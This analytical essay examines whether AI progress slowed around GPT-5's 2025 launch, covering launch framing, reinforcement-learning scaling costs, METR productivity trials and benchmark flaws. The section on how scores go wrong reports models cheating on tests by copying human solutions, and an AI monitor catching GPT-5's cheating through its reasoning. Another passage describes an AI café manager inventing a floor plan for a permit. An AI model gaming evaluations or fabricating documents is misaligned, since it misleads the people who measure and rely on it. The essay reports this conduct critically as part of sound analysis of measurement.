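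GPT-4.5 was still poorly received. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and had regarded this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, and by then such training was the cheaper way to improve a model's coding. Its performance supports the view that scaling still worked, and its commercial failure explains why OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.

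OpenAI also had a better model than GPT-5. A commentator Mowshowitz quotes pointed out that the company had an unreleased reasoning model, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A launch shows what a company has decided to sell, and in August 2025 OpenAI was selling a fast, inexpensive model to hundreds of millions of people.

### The stronger case for a slowdown

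In the second half of 2025, a better argument for slower progress circulated among specialists. It concerned the reasoning models behind the previous year's rapid gains and did not depend on GPT-5's release.

Many researchers had hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve models at everything else, just as teaching them to follow instructions had helped with almost every kind of request. But the gains from this reasoning training did not spread in the same way to messy tasks, whose answers are hard to check. 80,000 Hours describes a senior employee of an AI company who lengthened his AGI timeline for this reason. Broad generalisation had been one plausible route to very rapid progress, and he had now ruled it out.

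The gains from longer thinking time also looked hard to repeat. Earlier models had answered almost at once, so developers could raise thinking time to a minute and keep it affordable. There were not enough chips in the world to raise it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. 80,000 Hours attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to thinking time, so most of that improvement looked like a one-time gain.

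Some evidence goes against that estimate. Ord, whose analysis it draws on, acknowledges that reasoning models beat the models they were built from on mathematics and science even with their thinking turned off, so training had made them somewhat better as well as letting them use more thinking time.

Developers could in principle make up for a limit on thinking time by doing more reinforcement learning, which they pay for once rather than for every question. Ord argued that this would be prohibitively expensive. He began with a chart that OpenAI published alongside o1, in which one panel shows scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising with longer thinking time and the other shows them rising with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord inferred that each covered a hundredfold increase.

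A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added roughly half as much to the score, going from 20% to 80% would need twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord checked this estimate against OpenAI's training curves for o1 and o3, which together show a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

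Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would match one GPT-sized jump, which is 100 times as much training. Earlier estimates, including one from Epoch, had found that 1,000 times as much thinking has the same effect. That is three tenfold increases, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so the jump would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

| Gain | From more pretraining | From more thinking time | From more reinforcement learning |
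|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% on a mathematics test | about 20 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The "about 20 times" figure comes from the same conversion and does not appear in Ord's essay. 80,000 Hours reported his result as meaning that reinforcement learning was a millionth as efficient as pretraining. But Ord's million is how many times reinforcement learning would need to be scaled up, compared with 100 times for pretraining.

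Until then, developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total computing used in training, because they had started from almost none. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that it had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to the total. Increasing Grok 4's reinforcement learning another millionfold would require replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and would use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that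 the industry might have lost the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence.

### How that case fared in 2026

The argument about thinking time weakened first. In January 2026, Wiblin warned that some AI agents already cost as much per hour as a human software engineer, and that rising costs would slow progress. He took much of this back in July because Redwood Research had analyzed METR's tasks and found that as models became able to complete longer tasks, the cost stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge.

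Models were thinking hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years before, but mainly because they were doing bigger jobs, which also take people longer. Wiblin cautions that this is one analysis of one benchmark. A company could also let a model think 30 times as long and still pay only about what a person costs, which by Ord's rule of thumb would raise a score from 20% to around 65%. Like the original gain from thinking time, this could happen only once, and Wiblin expects the returns to fall off at some point.

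Costs also fall after a capability first appears. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that new and harder tasks tend to need a lot of inference, which must be paid for on every use. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

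Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found the same combination in a large set of benchmark prices in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of any fixed level of performance fell very fast. Epoch warns that small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, so the savings on real work may be smaller than benchmarks suggest.

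Epoch AI also considered the evidence for Ord's 10,000-fold figure thin, since he had read it off a few points on charts without numbered axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common one. If developers doubled the slope Ord measured, reinforcement learning would work as well as thinking time, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times as much, though that is still a great deal of computing.

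The two sides had agreed that developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the existing rate for long. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that they could not do so for much more than a year, because reinforcement learning would soon make up most of training costs. It expected developers to return to larger training runs, whereas Ord thought pretraining had stalled and longer thinking was the only way left to improve models.

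Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, is the best available test of that disagreement. Anthropic has not disclosed its size, but Wiblin repeats a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters as the company's earlier Opus models. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Mythos made about six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, improvement returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin thinks a much larger pretraining run gives a single jump, after which the old trend resumes. Two data points cannot prove this, but they are evidence against the view that making models larger had stopped improving them.

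Claude Opus 4.5's results had already shown in November 2025 that the smaller methods were not exhausted. Its time horizon on METR's newer tasks was 320 minutes, 50% longer than GPT-5's. The best explanation Wiblin could find was that more data, computing and reinforcement learning had made errors rare enough for long chains of steps to succeed. These results count against the plateau that commentators announced in August 2025, but they do not refute Ord's forecast, because he expected appreciable slowing to start in 2027.

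### What GPT-5 ruled out and what it left open

OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 raised the possibility that developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly and that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast. Wildeford reasoned that, if so, GPT-5 should have been a large jump in capability, and it was not. In a review of GPT-5 published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that the data did not fit an early, aggressive speed-up in which each doubling of the time horizon comes much faster than the last.

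The launch was also informative about the very near future. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan was badly wrong about AGI in general, but considered his view that AGI was not imminent reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had in development. GPT-5 did not justify the same confidence about the next several years. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles called the trend that GPT-5 had matched "pretty nuts" and expected it to transform the world if it continued.

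Wildeford had hoped that GPT-5 would add reasoning training to a base model as large as GPT-4.5, which would show whether the gains from pretraining and reasoning training combine. GPT-5's speed suggested to him that OpenAI had used a smaller base model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so the question stayed open until Anthropic trained Mythos.

GPT-5 gave even less evidence about whether reasoning skills would carry over to work that is hard to check. Wildeford saw almost no new information on professional work or on errands such as booking hotels, and he noticed that GPT-5's writing got worse when it thought for longer. Opus 4.5 did make agents useful, but 80,000 Hours attributed any such gain to Anthropic training its models for that kind of work, not to reasoning skills carrying over by themselves.

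By July 2026 models had improved at messy tasks but were still poor at them. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Wiblin reports that the best results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, while its creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. In Stockholm, a café with an AI manager opened with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 two months later. The loss proves little, because most new cafés fail, but the manager also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Wiblin knows of no test that measures whether models are improving faster on clean tasks or on messy ones, and he ranks that among the most important unanswered questions for forecasting AI's effects on society.

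## How names, defaults and comparisons shape what a launch seems to show

R1 looked better than its scores and GPT-5 looked worse than its own, partly because of how each was released. Launch framing means the features of a release that change how capable a model seems without changing what it can do, such as the model's name, its reported cost, the version people see first and what rivals released that week.

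Mowshowitz based his "reverse DeepSeek moment" argument on such features. He listed the circumstances that had made R1 look better than it was and found counterparts to most of them at GPT-5's launch: wrong ideas about cost, an unfamiliar style of answer, timing, a story about momentum, and commentators who welcomed the news. These lowered people's opinion of GPT-5, although he thought its stronger versions were the best in their classes.

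Anyone can draw up such a list after a disappointing launch, so the list alone proves little. The evidence is more persuasive when people's impression changed while the model stayed the same, which happened a few times in GPT-5's first week.

### The name

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect each new GPT number to bring a much bigger model and a large gain in ability. GPT-5 was instead a refinement, which OpenAI would once have called something like GPT-4.5. In Transformer's view, OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger model from its new data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) raised expectations further by promising "a significant leap in intelligence" over every earlier model.

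Most Americans who tried DeepSeek's R1 had probably never used an earlier DeepSeek model, so almost anything good would have surprised them.

Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI considered the name GPT-5 for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 in turn, but decided that each fell short of what it wanted. He would have used it for o1, which he saw as the clearest change of method since GPT-4.

The name matters for policy because OpenAI had defended gradual releases as a way for society to learn. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI. If officials judge the pace of AI progress from launches, a misleading name leads them to misjudge it.

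### The model people compare with

According to SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, more than 99% of ChatGPT's free users had never used a reasoning model by August 2025. R1 was therefore probably the first one tried by most people who downloaded DeepSeek's app in January 2025. They would have compared it with the free version of ChatGPT, although the fair comparison was with o1, so DeepSeek got credit for an advance that OpenAI had made four months earlier.

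GPT-5 had the opposite problem, because o1 and o3 had already taken away much of the surprise. One common complaint was that people had waited two years for a small update. Peter Gostev, an AI commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this "demonstrably false". The complaint combines the time since GPT-4 with the gain since o3. GPT-5's time horizon was 47% longer than o3's, and spreading that gain over the 29 months since GPT-4 gives a doubling time of more than four years. Measuring the gain and the time from the same model gives six to seven months.

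### What people got by default

DeepSeek offered R1 in a free app without ads. In late January the app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse 122* attributes to an update that let users switch on R1. The app also showed the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a post from that week, calls the visible reasoning fun to watch and says it "inspires trust". Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* treats showing the reasoning as central to the app's success. Seeing the reasoning can help users catch mistakes, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

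GPT-5 was several models under one name. Software called a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one called GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had measured its launch scores at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might get. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, pointed out the wide range in quality in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025). GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its high setting, but at its minimal setting it ranked below GPT-4.1, one of the models it had replaced in ChatGPT.

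The launch introduced millions of people to the stronger version, the reasoning models, but most users did not use one on a given day. Altman reported that after the launch the daily share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, rose from 7% to 24%, according to Willison (2025).

The router also broke on launch day. The next day, in an update posted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised better routing and double the usage limits for Plus subscribers. The fault changed the impression GPT-5 made without changing the underlying models.

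Both companies ran short of capacity. DeepSeek briefly limited new registrations to Chinese mobile numbers, which looked like proof of its popularity. OpenAI's limits affected existing customers, who had also lost the older models they were used to.

Some of the anger was about GPT-5's personality. OpenAI had cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests, and had warned that such cuts can make users less satisfied. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, describes users who missed GPT-4o's warmth and compared its successor to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It considered the reduced flattery an improvement, but many users took it for a decline in quality.

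### The price story and the timing

People thought R1 had cost less than it did, which made Chinese progress look miraculously cheap. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek*, blamed commentators more than the company for the confusion over V3's training bill. With GPT-5, many assumed that OpenAI had paid for a much larger model. They therefore overestimated its cost, and further spending looked futile.

Timing helped R1 and hurt GPT-5. According to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, V3 attracted only muted attention in December because the field had already moved on to reasoning models. R1 came out a few weeks later, when reasoning models were in fashion and OpenAI had not yet released o3. GPT-5 came out two days after a new Anthropic model.

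The announcement of o3 in December 2024 was stronger evidence about AI progress than either launch, but it received much less attention. Over the previous year, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72%. Time's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that in the weeks after the announcement, many mainstream news sites did not mention o3, while headlines in major newspapers suggested that AI was slowing down. The announcement presented only results, and the public could not try o3 until April.

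### Judging answers without the label

A proper experiment on launch framing would give people the same model under different names. LMArena comes close by hiding models' names when people vote, though voters can still see each model's style. GPT-5 narrowly ranked first there while newspapers were calling it a disappointment.

Expert judges could see differences between versions of GPT-5. OpenAI had outside specialists compare answers to more than 1,000 work-related questions. The specialists preferred GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version, to GPT-5 Thinking 67.8% of the time. Because OpenAI ran the comparison itself, the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

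Framing explains only part of GPT-5's reception. Wildeford followed testers with good records in their own fields, including a mathematician and an election forecaster. They knew which version to use, and most still found GPT-5 only slightly better than what they already had. Framing can explain why the public thought progress had stopped, but specialists were right that GPT-5 was a modest step beyond o3.

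### If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5

Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by calling o3 GPT-5. If OpenAI had done so in April 2025 and called the August model GPT-5.5, the release dates, scores and prices would have been the same.

| | What happened | With o3 named GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of "GPT-5" | August 2025 | April 2025 |
| Its time horizon on METR's original tasks | 138 minutes | 94 minutes |
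| Gain over GPT-4 | 26 times | 17 times |
| Doubling time since GPT-4 | 187 days | 185 days |
| OpenAI's August release | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, with a horizon 47% longer than GPT-5's |

If OpenAI had released o3 as GPT-5, the model with that name would have been weaker, but people would probably have liked it more because they would have compared it with GPT-4o and o1. The model released in August would then have looked like a half-step upgrade that lengthened the time horizon by 47% in under four months, and few people would have called that a plateau.

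A forecaster's AGI timeline should not depend on a model's name, because the name doesn't change any measurement that bears on the timeline. Someone whose median moved from 2030 to 2035 after GPT-5's launch can test that update by asking whether their median would have moved as far if the same model had been called GPT-5.5. If not, part of the change came from the name.

This alternative nearly happened. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would include o3 in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, according to Willison (2025). OpenAI reversed the decision in April. Two of its reasons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*, were that combining everything had proved harder than expected and that OpenAI now thought it could make GPT-5 much better. Under the February plan, GPT-5 would have contained the gains of both o3 and the August model, so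 it would have looked like a larger leap, but the public would have waited longer for it.

Such choices affect long-run trends less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several ways of choosing which models to count. One includes every model that set a record, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions each way.

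### Brundage's speed and price tiers

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head, offered another reason why people disagree about the pace of progress. As Mowshowitz summarises it, AI improves steadily at any given speed, cost and level of public access, but the rate looks different for each combination of these. Progress looks slowest among the quick, cheap models that most people use, faster among models that reason at length, and fastest among the most expensive models and those that companies keep for internal use.

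Fast models look slow to improve partly because people ask them simple questions. Last year's model often already answered these correctly, which leaves a better model little room to do better.

GPT-5 shows the effect of comparing models across tiers. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz judged each version against its predecessor. The first three rows of the table follow his verdicts, and the last two show what happened to people who changed tier.

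| Model before the launch | Version of GPT-5 used | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fast | Little improvement, apart from personality |
| o3 | Thinking | Substantial upgrade |
| o3-pro | Pro | Substantial upgrade |
| GPT-4o | Thinking, chosen by the router | A very large gain, most of which o1 and o3 had already brought to paying users |
| o3 | Fast, chosen by the router | Worse answers to hard questions |

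A subscriber in the last row could honestly report that AI had got worse, even though each tier had improved or held level, while a free user in the row above could report a breakthrough. Neither user's experience measures how much the frontier advanced between April and August.

Most people still see the fastest tier first. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that they got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says most users don't want to wait minutes for an answer. In 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, free users got GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions.

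The choice of model tier also affected the debate over acceleration in November 2026. Mowshowitz noted that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Forecasts of automated AI research depend mostly on internal models, since companies can use them in their own work before anyone else sees them. Forecasts of AI's effect on most workers depend more on cheap models.

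### What a company's choice of product reveals

A launch's framing gives some evidence about a company's progress, because companies choose the framing partly based on what they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would give a modest model the GPT-5 name 30% of the time if it had a big leap nearly ready, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Using the name for a modest model would then be evidence against a coming leap, with a likelihood ratio of 2. A forecaster who had thought the two cases equally likely should lower the chance of a leap from 50% to 33%. A name can therefore reasonably change beliefs about OpenAI's next few releases, but it should change an AGI forecast much less, since other companies and methods also affect the date.

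OpenAI's earlier naming decisions were similarly informative. InfoQ's *OpenAI Cancels o3 Release and Announces Roadmap for GPT 4.5, 5* (2025) describes internal reports that the model code-named Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, was only marginally better than GPT-4.

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that let outsiders check the progress implied by its model names. *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that the company tracks how well its models predict the next token of text they have not seen, with a lower score being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the score then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

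Anyone who inferred in August 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stopped producing gains was therefore largely right, and blaming the launch's framing for that impression would have hidden this. But Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a quirk of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The figures also leave out reasoning training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress in those years, so even a correct inference about pretraining was a poor guide to when AGI would arrive.

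OpenAI's decision to optimise GPT-5 for cost is harder to interpret. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz argued that a company expecting AI to replace many workers within five years would not be becoming a consumer business. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI is in effect several companies, and that most of its customers want to pay nothing. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review of GPT-5 suggested that OpenAI wanted the smallest model that would match its competitors, and perhaps one that would not alarm the public. According to Roytburg, Altman told reporters that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. He had an interest in saying so, though OpenAI's mathematics result that summer supported his claim.

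A company may also hold back a model because it is good. Mowshowitz argued that a developer with an exceptional coding model and easy access to capital has reason not to release it, since rivals could use it in their research or train models to imitate it. If that becomes common, outsiders will learn less about the frontier from a quiet year of launches than they did in 2025. They would then depend on what companies agree to disclose, and Mother Jones reports that groups such as METR still get access only when companies allow it.

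## When benchmark scores and users' experience disagree

Launch framing cannot explain every disagreement between a model's scores and users' experience. The benchmark-impression gap is the difference between how capable a model looks on tests and how capable people find it when they use it. A forecaster can follow the benchmark trend despite users' disappointment if the tests are more accurate, but if users' impressions are more accurate, the trend may reflect abilities that matter less for AGI.

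The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. He defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he expects it within a decade or two. He thinks current models fall short because they cannot learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a new training programme for every small judgement that a human employee picks up at work.

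His view came partly from his own use of the models. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours on AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at this work, and the experience lengthened his timeline.

AI models' usefulness has since grown faster than Patel expected, by one of his own measures. In December 2025 he forecast that they would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to be earning money at an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. This growth weakens the claim that models become useful only slowly, though it doesn't show that they can now learn on the job.

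### What programmers believed and what METR measured

METR tested usefulness directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

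The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which suggested that they would be useful tools, and the programmers in the trial agreed. Measured time was better evidence, and it showed that both the scores and the programmers' impressions were misleading about these programmers' speed. The trial therefore doesn't show that users notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

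The 95% interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers were experts on large, mature projects with strict standards, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed other kinds of programmers or that later models would have the same effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut working time by 18% for the ten who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI at any price METR offered. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting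 tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 alone.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected this difference because AI makes it easy to do things that would not otherwise be worth doing, such as making a dashboard for a research project that has little need for one.

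The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results could both be true, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but METR has other reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

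### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

On 12 August 2025, five days after GPT-5's launch, METR's *Research Update* (2025) offered a possible explanation for the slowdown. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in its trial, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. This fits the model's time horizon of about an hour, so the tests were a fair measure of whether the code worked.

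METR's reviewers then examined 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that each would take a person another 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole job. A benchmark scored by these tests alone would have counted all four as successes.

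Transformer reported the finding in the same week that it noted GPT-5's time horizon was on trend. The two results are compatible because METR had studied an older model. Its finding was a reason to doubt how well the trend reflects performance on real work, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 had fallen below the trend.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without being told who had written them. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

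When METR showed maintainers human-written code that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of it. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

As with the gap Naam found at OpenAI, whether this gap is growing matters more for a forecast. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is weak evidence that the gap is growing. When METR counted only models that had set a record at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

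The study also found that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards, even when its code worked. The benchmark could not measure this difference, but GPT-5's critics could have noticed it, so a programmer who preferred Claude in August 2025 may have been right about the product. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can respond to a reviewer's comments. It also says that better instructions would probably fix many of the faults.

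### More code and slightly more software

If AI-written code needs a lot of checking, we would expect companies to write much more code without shipping many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Saved code changes rose 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they had agents that work alone.

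The gain shrank at each later stage. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in code changes came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four major app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, so their impression of the gain again far exceeded the increase in final output.

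Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to people, who still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of the standard formula shows how strong the limit is:

output = (a × AI^−3 + (1 − a) × human^−3)^(−1/3)

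The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Human and AI effort both start at 1, and a is the weight on AI effort. If AI effort rises to 2.8, the 180% increase, output rises 30% when a is 0.57. With the same weight, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 33%, because human effort would limit it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)* describes the same bottleneck inside one company that had set a "2x" mandate. AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes, and the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped by having people check less, and the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Quality did not obviously collapse, since the number of changes that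 developers later had to undo grew more slowly than the total number of changes.

### How scores go wrong

Benchmarks can also be flawed themselves. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, a post for a company that sells coding tools, summarises OpenAI's two complaints as badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training.

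Contamination raises a score because a model can remember answers, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. As models approached about 84%, they could have appeared to stall even if they were still improving, and a model that scored much higher might have been remembering answers.

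METR's maintainers found much less of this problem. They reviewed some of the code that the automatic tests had rejected, which covered 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of them. However, METR checked whether particular AI solutions were correct, while OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject any correct solution. METR's sample also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

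A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models. The higher figure is better evidence of what developers can already get from the model, but comparing it with older models' scores on the standard harness would exaggerate the pace of progress.

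Models also cheat, and the designers of a test with long tasks may not anticipate every way to do so. In METR's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes found the human programmer's solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system caught many cases of cheating by reading GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. By mid-2026 cheating had made METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. A user would usually notice that an agent had copied an answer or left the job undone, so users' experience is a useful check when a score jumps unexpectedly.

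### Why steady progress can feel sudden

Users' experience is a poor guide to the speed of progress, as Karpathy's reversal shows. In October 2025, he dismissed AI agents and thought it would take another decade to make them work. In December, after trying newer ones, he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Yet between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew by only about half.

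If Wiblin is right that errors at each step had become rarer, there is a threshold below which handing over a well-defined job becomes faster than doing it. Suppose a job takes a programmer two hours. An AI agent needs 50 steps to do it, and any mistake ruins the result. Writing the instructions and checking the work take her an hour, and if the agent fails she does the job herself. Her average time in minutes is then:

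60 + (chance of failure) × 120

| Error rate per step | Chance that the agent succeeds | Programmer's average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 178 minutes |
| 4% | 13% | 164 minutes |
| 2% | 36% | 136 minutes |
| 1% | 61% | 107 minutes |
| 0.5% | 78% | 87 minutes |

The agent improves steadily, with its error rate halving in every row. But a programmer who always picks the faster method gets no benefit until the error rate falls to about 1.4%, and then the benefit grows quickly. She might reasonably call agents useless at 2% and a breakthrough at 0.5%. At 2%, using the agent anyway would make her 14% slower. The numbers are invented, and real agents can often correct their own mistakes, but the same reasoning could help explain why METR measured a slowdown in early 2025 but programmers were enthusiastic by the end of the year.

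Karpathy's October judgement was therefore good evidence about agents that month. But he was wrong to base a ten-year forecast on it, because someone who has not yet benefited from agents cannot tell from experience how close the agents are to becoming useful. The excitement in December was equally weak evidence that progress had sped up.

### Work that is easy to check

Patel, a heavy user, found the models worse than their reputation. Greenblatt, who has also spent a great deal of time trying to automate work with them, found the opposite for software tasks that a computer can easily check and that need no new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies'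 own work, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's.

An agent can do a very long job if it can check its own progress. It writes tests, works until its code passes them, and then improves both. A bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks that are easy to check.

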